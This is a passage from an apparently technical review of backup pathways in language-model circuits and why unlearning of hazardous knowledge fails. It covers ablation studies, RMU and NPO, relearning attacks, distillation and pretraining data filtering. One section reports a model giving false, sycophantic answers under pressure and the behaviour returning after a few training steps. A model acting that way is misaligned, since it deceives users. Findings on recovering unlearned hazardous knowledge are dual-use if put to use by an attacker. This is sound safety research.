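For the name movers, the correlation was only 0.204, even though CoAx found the documented backups with an AUC of 0.941. That AUC requires only that the eight documented backups rank high, while the correlation depends on the order of all the candidates. Many candidates may provide almost no repair, so their order could be mostly noise. CoAx looks useful for shortlisting backups, but its scores are a poor estimate of how much each unit would compensate.

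The researchers also tried eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, none of which has documented backups. They removed the four heads most involved in continuing repeated sequences, along with ten more chosen by CoAx. In every model, this did more damage than removing the same four with ten random heads, and on average the damage was 6.70 times as great. The gradient-based score, which had reached only 0.665 in GPT-2 small, did slightly better than CoAx here, with an average of 6.86. Qwen2.5-7B raised both averages considerably, with a ratio of about 22 for each method.

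### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies a unit's incoming connections by how they combine. It distinguishes AND gates, which need all of their inputs, OR gates, which need only one, and ADDER gates, which sum the separate contributions of each input.

The researchers sorted the connections by running two searches on GPT-2 small's indirect-object task. One looked for connections whose ablation damages the answer, and the other for connections that help restore it when the rest of the model is processing a changed prompt. They classed a connection as AND if only the ablation search found it, OR if only the restoration search did, and ADDER if both did.

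They then removed either one or two connections from each gate. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The inputs to OR gates came almost exclusively from heads with the same role, as one would expect of backups, whereas AND gates combined heads with different roles. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output.

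The classification depends on how many connections each search keeps. If the ablation search keeps more, for example, some ADDER connections will appear only on its list, and the researchers will misclassify them as AND. Chen and colleagues kept equal numbers in both searches, which they treat as an assumption. Real units can also fall between the types. The backup heads in GPT-2 small add to the margin in the intact model, like inputs to an ADDER gate, but they add more once the name movers are removed, which is closer to how inputs to an OR gate behave.

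### Two opposite signs

The gates differ in how the damage from ablating units together compares with the sum of the damage from ablating each one alone. Suppose units A and B together account for 9 points of a score.

| Arrangement | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Joint loss / summed losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping (partly AND) | 6 | 6 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Separate (ADDER) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 1 |
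| Backups (partly OR) | 1 | 1 | 9 | 4.5 |

In the first row, 3 points depend on A alone, 3 on B alone, and 3 need both, perhaps because a signal passes through A and then B. The sum of the single losses counts those last 3 points twice. In the third row, 1 point depends on A alone, 1 on B alone, and either can supply the remaining 7, so the single losses don't include those 7 points. The interaction, which is the joint loss minus the sum of the single losses, is 9 − 12 = −3 in the first row and 9 − 2 = +7 in the third.

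Researchers have used the word "redundancy" for both. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million single cells. The study ablated learned features in sets of three, with one feature each from layers 0, 5 and 11, and measured the effects on features in layer 17. Kendiukhov expressed each effect as Cohen's d, a change in the average divided by the typical spread, and calculated

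ratio = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|).

The average ratio was 0.59 for triplets from the same biological pathway, compared with 0.74 in an earlier study of pairs. Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy increases with the number of ablated features, and that each feature carries a sufficient copy of its pathway's information.

Of the roughly 5,000 triplet effects that Kendiukhov compared, 94% were smaller than the sum of the single effects, and only seven were larger. If each feature were sufficient, removing one would do little damage while the others remained, and the ratio would be above 1. A more natural explanation is that the features form a chain, with the one in layer 0 feeding the later ones, so that breaking any link stops the same signal. Another is that one ablation already lowers a layer-17 feature nearly as far as it can go.

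Much of the fall from 0.74 to 0.59 may also be arithmetic. Suppose each ablation alone does 1 unit of damage, of which 0.48 is its own and 0.52 comes from breaking a signal that needs all three features. Two ablations together then do 0.48 + 0.48 + 0.52 = 1.48 units, which is 0.74 of the sum of their separate effects. Three do 1.96 units, or 0.65 of the sum, even though the degree of overlap hasn't changed. The study also covers only eight triplets, so it provides little evidence about whether Geneformer has backups elsewhere.

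Both signs can occur in one circuit. Gong and colleagues compared joint and summed losses for the indirect-object heads in GPT-2 small:

| Heads removed | Sum of single losses | Joint loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

Testing only the name movers, or only the backups, would have shown a slight overlap and no sign that one group could compensate for the other. This compensation appears only when a test includes members of both groups.

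Excess joint damage also appears in much smaller models. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained ten four-layer transformers to sort lists of numbers and tested them on longer lists than those used in training. Ye picked out components that had large gradients but seemed unimportant when ablated. Removing one of these components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all of them together lowered it by 43.8 points.

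Ye describes this as 14 times the expected damage, but that figure compares the joint loss with the average single loss. The joint loss is at most about seven times the sum of the single losses, because a joint ablation involves at least two components, and the ratio shrinks as more components are ablated. The joint loss varied from 10 to 73 points between models. Ye selected components partly for their small individual effects, which makes a disproportionately large joint loss more likely. Ye also counted a list as correct only if every number was in the right place, so small errors can add up undetected until the whole answer fails.

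### A search that found no backup

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for backups in a different task and found none. Their prompts were pairs such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which should end with a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which should end with something like a storm. They scored four models by the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of nouns for things.

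To find the circuit, the researchers ran a model on the second prompt but gave selected connections the activity they have on the first. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the difference in score that this restores. The smallest circuits that reached 85% faithfulness used 1.7% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and 7–13% in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B.

The researchers then deleted each circuit and searched the rest of the model for another. The best replacement restored less than 0.05% of the difference in every model. Even when they deleted only the 20 highest-ranked connections, the best replacement restored between 1.6% and 5.6%. Because they searched after the deletion, they could have found a backup that is inactive while the main route is intact.

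This is good evidence that these models have no second route that avoids those 20 connections, but it doesn't rule out backups further along. One of the highest-ranked connections runs from the input to the first MLP layer, which seems to prepare information about the verb for later layers. If every route starts there, cutting that connection disables them all. Punzo and colleagues add that a backup might be too spread out for their search to find, or might appear only with other data or another objective. Deleting the full circuit from Llama 3.2 removed 42,230 connections, some of which could have belonged to a backup.

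Ablating a shared early stage may be of little use for removing a capability, because other abilities are likely to need that stage too. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits are task-specific, using six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. For circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks, found with the search method that Punzo and colleagues used, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. A second search method gave a gap of 5.4 points.

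Li and Subramani also compared each circuit with a random set of components of the same size and type. The circuit mattered more for most tasks, but only slightly more for the logic task, even though many of the same components recurred from prompt to prompt. A backup could explain that result, but so could a search that selects components with large gradients and little importance, like those in Ye's sorting models. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a further ablation with the circuit already removed.

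### Where the genetic analogy strains

Researchers have to choose what counts as a unit of a network, a decision geneticists don't usually face with genes, and the choice changes the result. When Li and Subramani used individual neurons instead of heads and MLP blocks, the gap between a task's own circuit and the others grew from 0.7 to 29.4 points. But the neurons differed from prompt to prompt. Units that appeared for at least half of a task's prompts typically made up 89% of a single prompt's circuit when the units were heads and MLP blocks, but only 4% when they were neurons. Learned features in one model, Gemma 2 2B, behaved much like neurons.

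Whether a component has a backup can depend on the choice of unit. If two routes run through different neurons in the same MLP block, ablating the block removes both, and the block appears to be a single essential unit. Ablating neurons instead may reveal two groups that cover for each other. The search method also affects which components are found. For the same task, Li and Subramani's two methods produced circuits of heads and MLP blocks that shared only 23% of their combined components, while one of those methods produced circuits for different tasks that shared 56%.

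Ablation also differs from deleting a gene because the values that replace a unit's activation can give later units abnormal inputs. For this reason alone, a joint ablation might do more damage than the separate ablations combined, and the extra damage would look like evidence of a backup pathway.

Gong and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring on this point. Removing random sets of heads of the same size from GPT-2 small did roughly as much damage as the sum of the heads' single effects, so the 1.9-fold excess is not a general consequence of removing many heads. CoAx's AUC also stayed between 0.941 and 0.974 across four kinds of replacement value. When the researchers prevented LayerNorm from rescaling the stream, the AUC rose to 0.983, because heads that weren't backups no longer seemed to gain importance. These checks cover small sets of heads in a small model, and an edit meant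 to remove a whole field of knowledge could disturb the stream much more.

The choice of measurement scale causes more trouble in neural networks than in yeast, where fitness is at least a common standard. In the earlier example, two routes each added 3 logits to the right answer's margin, and they looked like backups when measured by accuracy. The table shows their effects measured by probability, for that total margin of 6 logits and for a smaller one of 2. With one wrong alternative, the probability of the right answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)).

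| Margin when intact | Without one route | Without both | Ratio in logits | Ratio in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 2 | −1 | −4 | 1 | 0.7 |

In the first row, removing one route lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.953, and removing both lowers it to 0.5, so the routes look like backups. In the second row, removing one route lowers it from 0.88 to 0.27, and removing both lowers it to 0.02, so the routes appear to overlap. Accuracy exaggerates the difference between the rows, because with a margin of 2, removing either route makes the answer wrong, as in an AND gate. The routes are the same in both rows, and only the rest of the network differs.

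Punzo and colleagues considered a score based on probabilities but chose logits, partly because the probabilities fell within too narrow a range. Gong and colleagues found that accuracy could also be a misleading way to choose between lists of possible backups. Removing the name movers and the documented backups left the model 71% accurate. Removing the name movers with CoAx's top eight instead left it 78% accurate, and removing them with the top eight from the gradient-based score left it only 18% accurate. The gradient-based list ranks first by lost accuracy, but it contained none of the documented backups, and its effect on the margin was the furthest from theirs.

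## Whether backup pathways explain why unlearning fails

In joint ablation experiments, the experimenter chooses which units to switch off. Unlearning instead retrains a model until its behaviour changes, and the training process determines which parts of the network change. Whether a backup could survive therefore depends on how each unlearning method changes the network.

### What RMU and NPO do

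RMU, the representation misdirection method published with WMDP, picks a random direction u and trains the model to move its activations on hazardous text, at a chosen layer, towards a long vector in that direction. The forget loss for one text is

L_forget = Σ ‖h(t) − c · u‖²,

where h(t) is the activation at token t, c sets the length of the vector, and the sum runs over the tokens in the text.

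Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, describe this as flooding the residual stream with noise, which obscures the model's access to the knowledge. They tested a variant that trains the model's activations toward their original values plus a random vector. It lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP score from 54.4% to 25.6% and its MMLU score from 58.4% to 55.9%. The direction mattered little, since adding one associated with truthful answers instead lowered the WMDP score to 28.2%. But training the model to remove whatever its activations contained along a random direction lowered the WMDP score only to 50.2%.

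With a random direction, the edit works mainly by adding noise. A model that matched the variant's target exactly would still carry its original signal, but later layers would receive a much weaker version because transformers usually rescale the residual stream before each layer. If the original activation has a length of 10 and the noise has a length of 100, the rescaling divides by a number about ten times larger than usual, so the original signal arrives at about a tenth of its usual strength.

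NPO (negative preference optimisation) acts on the model's output instead. It lowers the probability of hazardous text x by minimising the average of

−(2/β) · log σ(−β · log(π(x) / π₀(x))),

where π(x) is the probability that the edited model gives the text, π₀(x) is the probability that the original model gave it, σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β is a setting. With r for the ratio π(x)/π₀(x), each training step pushes the log-probability down with a weight of 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, so the weight is 1, the same as in gradient ascent. If β is 1, the weight is only about 0.02 once the text has become 100 times less likely. Gradient ascent keeps pushing at full strength, which can wreck the model.

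Researchers usually combine NPO with a retain loss, which in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) is the ordinary training loss on harmless text. The NPO loss does not specify which parts of the network should change.

### Four explanations for a capability's return

Unlearning may fail because the original route is intact but masked, because a backup takes over, or because the model rebuilds the capability from harmless knowledge. The knowledge may also survive in minor components, which are weak patterns within the same activations, because the edit mainly changed the strong ones.

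| Explanation | What an experimenter should observe |
|---|---|
| Masking | Undoing one general change restores many unrelated facts, and the original units supply the answers again |
| Backup | Units outside the edit matter little in the original model and much more after recovery, and ablating them stops the recovery |
| Minor components | Relearning reverses the changes to the strong patterns, and edits aimed at the weak patterns last longer |
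| Rebuilding | The model relearns no faster than one that never had the capability but has the same general knowledge, and facts that nobody could infer stay lost |

These explanations can be true together, and different ones may apply to different edits. Quick recovery is evidence against rebuilding, but it fits the other three about equally well.

### Facts that return without new teaching

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to distinguish whether retraining recovers hidden facts or teaches them again. They collected facts that reveal almost nothing about each other, such as the years of unrelated events in the 20th century. After making the model unlearn all of them, they retrained it on 628 and tested it on another 157. If unlearning had removed the knowledge, retraining on some facts shouldn't restore the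 others.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers. The researchers measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. This held for the dates, for MMLU questions and for a version of WMDP with less overlap between questions. Retraining still recovered much of the knowledge of dates even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25%.

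The recovery rate slightly overstates recovery because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scores 70% on four-choice questions, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 62%, which is 81% of the original model's lead over guessing. This is still far more recovery than rebuilding can explain, since a model can't infer the date of one event from the date of another.

Masking is a natural explanation because undoing a single change that hides many facts can restore them all at once. Backups could also restore the facts together, but only if the facts share a backup pathway that retraining on some of them strengthens for the rest.

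Deeb and Roger tested how masked facts behave in a model where they knew where the facts were. They trained only the first half of its layers on random birthdays until the model scored 98%, then changed only the second half to unlearn them. Accuracy fell to 35%, although the model still scored 82% on other birthdays it was meant to keep. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%. Masking can therefore produce the observed pattern, but this doesn't prove that RMU and the other methods hide pretrained facts in the same way.

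### Direct evidence of masking

An MLP layer outputs a sum of stored vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the input. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) restored different parts of unlearned LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B models to find out what unlearning changes. According to Lee, Kim and Jo's summary in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026), unlearning changed the coefficients in the final layers but left the stored vectors, and so the knowledge, intact.

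Lee and colleagues developed a score for how deeply an edit goes. At each layer, they copy the unlearned model's activations into the original model and measure how far the log-probability of the right answer falls. They compare this fall, d_unl, with the fall caused by activations from a model that never learned the fact, d_never:

score = Σ min(d_unl, d_never) / Σ d_never.

The sums cover the layers where d_never is large enough to measure, and any negative d_unl counts as zero. Suppose d_never is 1, 2 and 3 in three successive layers. If d_unl is 0, 0 and 3, the first two layers still carry the fact and the third doesn't, and the score is 3/6, or 0.5. Complete erasure would score 1. As a check, the researchers scored one-billion-parameter models that had never seen 10%, 50% or 100% of the test facts. These models scored 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00.

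A low score shows that the unlearned model still represents the fact somewhere. It doesn't show which pathway carried the information, because a backup could have supplied what reaches a given layer.

*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* provides more specific evidence of masking. For some unlearning methods, removing a direction from the activations raised the model's score on the forgotten material, while removing random directions had no significant effect. Removing part of an activation is unlikely to supply missing knowledge, so the knowledge was probably still there but suppressed. However, there was no confirmed recovery for two of the methods, one based on gradient ascent and the other on NPO, so this simple kind of masking isn't universal.

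In a related test, Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, gave a fine-tuned model the activations that its predecessor produced at an intermediate layer. The model then behaved like its predecessor and showed knowledge that unlearning had suppressed, so its later layers could still use that knowledge. But because the activations came from the earlier model, this test can't show whether the fine-tuned model still had the knowledge in its own early layers.

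### Fine-tuned facts and pretrained facts

Deeb and Roger got different results for facts they had taught the model themselves. They fine-tuned it on randomly generated names and birth years, then unlearned those facts. At first the unlearned facts seemed recoverable, but the dataset had accidentally given some names more than one birthday. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post about the work, reports that retraining no longer recovered the facts after they fixed the error.

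In the corrected paper, however, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers. A rate below 35% may mean almost no recovery, because guessing gives 25% and a model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining.

One possible reason for the difference is that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Another, suggested by a commenter on the post, is that random birthdays have no connection to anything else the model has learned, so it has to store each one in isolation. A reply points out that exact dates of historical events are also fairly isolated, yet they were about as recoverable as WMDP and MMLU facts.

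The backup explanation offers a third reason. A pretrained fact appears in many contexts, so a model may develop several routes to it, whereas the birthdays all appeared in much the same form. But the RMU result counts against this as a general account of recovery, because the birthdays returned after RMU even though they had little chance to acquire several routes. It seems more likely that RMU hid the birthdays.

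Only one of the four datasets contained fine-tuned facts, and those facts were also random, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of randomness. It still suggests that tests using invented facts, including the one on which Lee and colleagues evaluated their score, may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for hazardous knowledge from pretraining.

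### Relearning compared with learning for the first time

Deeb and Roger's test suits facts better than skills, because a model may be able to work out a skill from related ones. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) tests rebuilding by comparing models that lost a skill with models that never had it. In one experiment, the models were trained on SMILES, a notation for writing molecules as strings of characters, and the skill was closing rings of atoms correctly. Models that had never had this skill needed 4 to 11 times as many training tokens to learn it as models that had lost it.

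If the models that had unlearned the skill were rebuilding it from general knowledge alone, they should have needed about as much training as the models that were never taught it. The difference means that something specific to the skill must have survived. However, these are small specialist models, and the never-taught ones did eventually learn the skill, so a developer's model could still rebuild it from general knowledge with enough training.

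*Lost but not erased* (2026) trained speech models on German for 8,400 updates and then only on French. These models later relearned German faster than models that had started with English. When the researchers exchanged layers between models that had been trained on German and models that had not, exchanging the earliest layers reduced this advantage most, which suggests that such traces can sit in early layers. The study tested ordinary forgetting rather than unlearning, but the same kind of exchange could show whether a recovered capability depends on the edited part of a language model or on some other part.

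### Minor components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for surviving knowledge in weak patterns of activation. They used principal component analysis to break down the variation in Llama-3.1-8B's MLP activations on hazardous text. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor components accounted for the rest. Gradient ascent mainly changed the dominant components. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of those changes, but much less of the changes to minor components.

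A simplified model of training predicts this difference. After T steps of retraining, the share of a change that has been reversed is roughly

1 − exp(−a · s² · T),

where s² is the variance along that component and a is a constant. If one component has 100 times the variance of another, then by the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change in the first, it has reversed only about 2% of the change in the second.

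The researchers therefore removed the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that training would focus on the minor ones. They combined this with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which pushes each MLP output away from its original direction. Some versions also used CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the weight updates. The table shows results on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Following Deeb and Roger, the researchers retrained the models on some questions and tested them on others.

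| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU, minor components | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR, minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

With the last method, the score recovered by only 5.7 points after retraining, compared with 26.0 for plain RMU. But most of the improvement came from CIR. Targeting minor components made almost no difference to RMU alone, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowledge survives mainly in those components. Adding this targeting to CIR lowered the score after retraining from 37.2% to 31.6%. Removing the same number of random directions instead left the score at 37.6%, so the choice of components did matter here.

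These results show that changes to minor components are harder to reverse. They don't show that the knowledge was stored in those components, since a mask made of such changes would also be harder to remove. They also give little support to the backup explanation. If a backup had taken over, the activations along the original route would not have had to return to their old values. But the researchers pooled activations from all layers, so they could have missed a backup that fed the same information back into the stream.

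### Removing a behaviour

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, tried to remove a behaviour while keeping the knowledge behind it. They used questions that a model answered correctly in a neutral setting but falsely when its instructions rewarded agreement with a mistaken user, and they paired the two settings in each training example. Their method, PACT, trains the model to note in its reasoning that it is under pressure to agree, and then to answer honestly. A simpler version, counterfactual distillation, trains it to reproduce the answer it gave in the neutral setting, as though the pressure were absent.

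Both methods worked well at first. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, originally gave the false answer to 71.1% of the questions in the relearning test. Distillation reduced this to 1.1% and PACT to 2.9%. After ten training steps on examples of the old behaviour, the rate rose to 65.2% for distillation and 59.3% for PACT. By contrast, 100 steps on honest answers to related questions left the distilled model at 2.2%, so not all further training undoes the edit.

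The behaviour seems to have returned partly because the edit left some of it in place. Ten similar examples made the original model give false answers to only 44% of the questions on which it had previously resisted the pressure. This comparison is imperfect, because those may have been the questions on which the model was hardest to sway. Probes gave more direct evidence. They showed that the edited model still detected the pressure, and that the edit had added an opposing shift in the late layers, which a few training steps could cancel. This is good evidence of masking, though the researchers meant to keep the knowledge underlying this behaviour.

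### Slower relearning

Plateau immunisation aims to slow relearning by making the loss on hazardous text almost flat around the model's released weights. Training follows the slope of the loss, so a flat region gives it little to follow. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, add a penalty equal to the improvement from one small step of hazardous training:

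penalty = L(θ) − L(θ − ρ · g/‖g‖) ≈ ρ · ‖g‖,

where L is the loss on hazardous text, θ is the model's weights, g is the slope of the loss and ρ is the step size. Their method, BECON, also makes the loss much more steeply curved in some directions than in others, which can slow training further.

One experiment used NPO, with and without BECON, to unlearn WMDP's biology material from Zephyr-7B, then retrained both models on samples of the removed material. Over three passes through the data, accuracy rose from 26% to 51% for the model unlearned with NPO alone but stayed at 26% for the one that also used BECON. In a separate test with 60 retraining samples, accuracy reached 63% without BECON and 36% with it.

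This doesn't mean that BECON removed more knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues say that it slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it. In another experiment, Llama-2-7B protected by BECON gave harmful answers 1.0% of the time after five passes through harmful data and 52.5% of the time after 100. Relearning speed therefore depends on the shape of the loss as well as on what the model still knows, so it can't show that an edit removed every route or that a backup took over.

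### The argument against a ready backup

The main objection to the backup explanation is that a working backup should keep the score up immediately after the edit. In GPT-2 small, the backup heads compensated for the missing name movers in the same forward pass. After RMU, WMDP scores fall almost to chance and stay there until someone retrains the model, so any backup that exists evidently can't maintain the score before retraining.

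Changing the prompt or rounding the weights doesn't seem to activate a backup pathway either, at least in one model. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) applied gradient ascent to Yi-6B, then tested it with rephrased questions, with worked examples from the forget set, and with its weights rounded to lower precision. None of these restored the forgotten knowledge. But gradient ascent can broadly damage a model, so this result may not apply to gentler methods.

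Backups should also be less likely to survive gradient-based unlearning than ablation, because unlearning recomputes the loss after every small change to the weights. If a backup starts supplying hazardous answers as the main route weakens, those answers keep the loss high, and the next steps weaken the backup too. The process resembles repeating a conditional screen hundreds of times, so even a backup that was silent in the original model can become a target partway through.

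RMU can disable backup pathways in later layers without changing their weights. Units in those layers all read from the residual stream, to which RMU has added noise, so a backup pathway there receives the same degraded input as the primary one.

### Backups that the score could miss

These arguments rule out a backup that is strong and already active on the test questions. They leave room for weaker ones.

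A backup may only partly make up for damage to the main route. Suppose the main route gives the right answer a lead of 4 logits and a backup adds 1. If unlearning turns the main route's contribution into −2, the right answer trails by 1 and the model gets the question wrong. The backup still contributes as much as before, but this can't be seen from accuracy. NPO could leave backups intact in this way because its updates shrink once the hazardous text has become unlikely.

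A backup may also be inactive on the prompts in both the forget set and the test. Training can only weaken routes that affect the loss, so it will miss one that becomes active only for another language, format or kind of question. A broader set of questions should then reveal the capability straight after the edit, without any retraining.

Finally, a weak backup may strengthen quickly. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* describes chess experiments in which some models trained on only 3% of the usual examples of how to move when in check. Once given the full set, they needed a quarter as much training as models that had trained on none. A little remaining skill can evidently save a lot of training, though the experiment doesn't show whether that skill used a separate route.

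Each reply makes the backup explanation harder to refute, so each needs its own evidence. A partial backup should be detectable in the logits even when accuracy is at chance. A backup that strengthens during retraining should contribute more at each stage, and ablating it should lower the recovered score. The relearning studies described here measured scores and activation patterns and used probes, but they do not establish which units supply the answers after recovery.

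### Edits that leave another route open

The backup explanation fits best when an edit is narrow. Dang and colleagues describe a family of unlearning methods that find the neurons or weights most responsible for the target knowledge, then remove or change only those. These methods are similar to ablating the name movers and have the same weakness. A search of the intact model can rank a backup as unimportant, so the edit leaves it untouched.

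Unlearning in a single language is another narrow edit. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) covers 174 combinations of language and script. After unlearning in one, fewer than 20% of the alternatives reached the same level of removal. Unlearning from Hindi questions in Roman letters had only a weak effect on the same questions in Hindi's own script. In a smaller test, *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) found that unlearning one fact in English carried over by about 50% to languages with similar words, but only weakly to Russian and Portuguese.

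In each of these examples, an edit clearly missed a route, but the missed route isn't necessarily a backup in the strict sense. The model already used its Russian route to answer Russian questions before the edit. That route would be a backup for the English one only if it became more important for English questions once the English route stopped working.

Routes for different languages can also overlap. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that facts in a multilingual model had a large part shared across languages and smaller parts specific to each language. Removing the shared part caused forgetting in every language tested, while removing a language-specific part mainly affected that language. Editing a part that all the routes share can therefore work without finding each route, as long as harmless abilities don't depend on that part.

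## Removal methods that do not require finding every route

A developer who can't find every route to a capability can instead control what a network learns or where that learning is stored. The developer can train a new or damaged network to copy an unlearned model's behaviour, leave the hazardous text out of training, or confine what the model learns from that text to certain weights and later delete them. All three methods involve training on large amounts of text, so they take more compute than briefly editing a finished model.

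### Copying only the outputs

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the student also learns capabilities that the teacher has but doesn't show.

Researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, aiming to then remove its Korean. They also trained an "oracle", a model of the same design that saw only English. They trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's outputs on both languages until almost no difference remained. When they retrained both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to match the oracle's outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The researchers found the same pattern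 in arithmetic when they tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

Two networks can therefore behave almost identically but differ in how easily they relearn. The experiment doesn't show whether the bilingual model kept a masked main route, a backup, or both, but a student trained from random weights starts with neither.

In practice a developer has no oracle, so the unlearned model serves as the teacher. For each token, the student minimises

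loss = Σ p_i · log(p_i / q_i),

where p_i is the teacher's probability for token i, q_i is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. In the earlier example, where a damaged main route contributes −2 logits and an intact backup +1, the teacher's outputs reflect only the total, −1. The student learns to produce that total and has no reason to build the two opposing parts, so an attacker can't recover the answer by undoing one of them.

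Distillation copies a route if it affects the teacher's outputs on the distillation text. If the teacher still answers hazardous questions in Hindi, and the text includes enough Hindi on the subject, the student can learn to answer them too. The result therefore depends on how well the teacher was unlearned. In the arithmetic test, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the skills it was meant to keep and 6.8% on those it was meant to lose. MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on the unwanted material, left the teacher with 80% and 1.3%. Students of the RMU teacher were less resistant to relearning than students of the MaxEnt teacher.

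### Damaging the whole network first

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It has three steps:

1. Unlearn the capability with an ordinary method. The result is the teacher.
2. Make a damaged copy of the teacher by shrinking its weights and adding noise.
3. Train the copy on the teacher's outputs until it regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained tasks, or until it has seen all the training text once.

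The second step sets the student's weights to

θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_teacher + α · β · N,

where N is random noise of the kind used to start a new network, α controls the amount of damage and β scales the noise. If both are 1, the student starts from scratch. In their main comparison with other methods, Lee and colleagues set α to 0.6 and β to 0.1, so each weight kept 40% of its value and gained noise at 6% of the usual strength.

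The damage affects the whole network, so the developer doesn't need to know where the backups are. But if α is below 1, weakened traces of every route remain, including any backups. This fits the finding that resistance to relearning rose with α. An α of 0.2 helped noticeably for Korean, while clear gains for arithmetic began at about 0.55. More damage also takes longer to repair. The noise scale β mattered much less.

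At its strongest settings, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60–80% of the compute that retraining needs. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, because only the unlearning step uses them.

The results on WMDP were weaker. The researchers used Gemma-2-2B, an open model with two billion parameters, and set α to 0.25 and β to 0, which shrinks every weight by a quarter and adds no noise. UNDO made both MaxEnt and RMU more resistant to relearning, but MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled for too short a time, since they used text amounting to 0.015% of the original training data, compared with 20–35% in the other tests. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that distilling for longer would close the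 gap.

### Leaving the material out of training

A model can't develop any route from hazardous text it never sees. *Deep Ignorance* tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on dual-use biology. The filter first checks each document for terms from a blocklist drawn from WMDP's biology forget set. A document with at least two of these terms goes to a small classifier, which determines whether to discard it. The classifier used less than 1% as much compute as training the model. A stricter version discards every document the blocklist catches, which was about 8% of documents in the main phase of training.

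The filtered models performed at chance on WMDP questions when they had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers found no decline in unrelated abilities. They then attacked the filtered models by retraining them on biothreat-related text for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training.

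An attacker could train on more than 300 million tokens, since that is only about 0.06% of the text the models were trained on. The researchers argue that good data may be harder to get than computing power, and note that WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, an unlearning method that pushes a model's activations on hazardous text away from their original directions. Harmless retraining might have reactivated a masked or dormant route in a filtered model, so the lack of improvement is some evidence that no such route existed.

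Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models answered biothreat questions well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at this, but no defence withstood retraining combined with such a passage.

### Text that the filter misses

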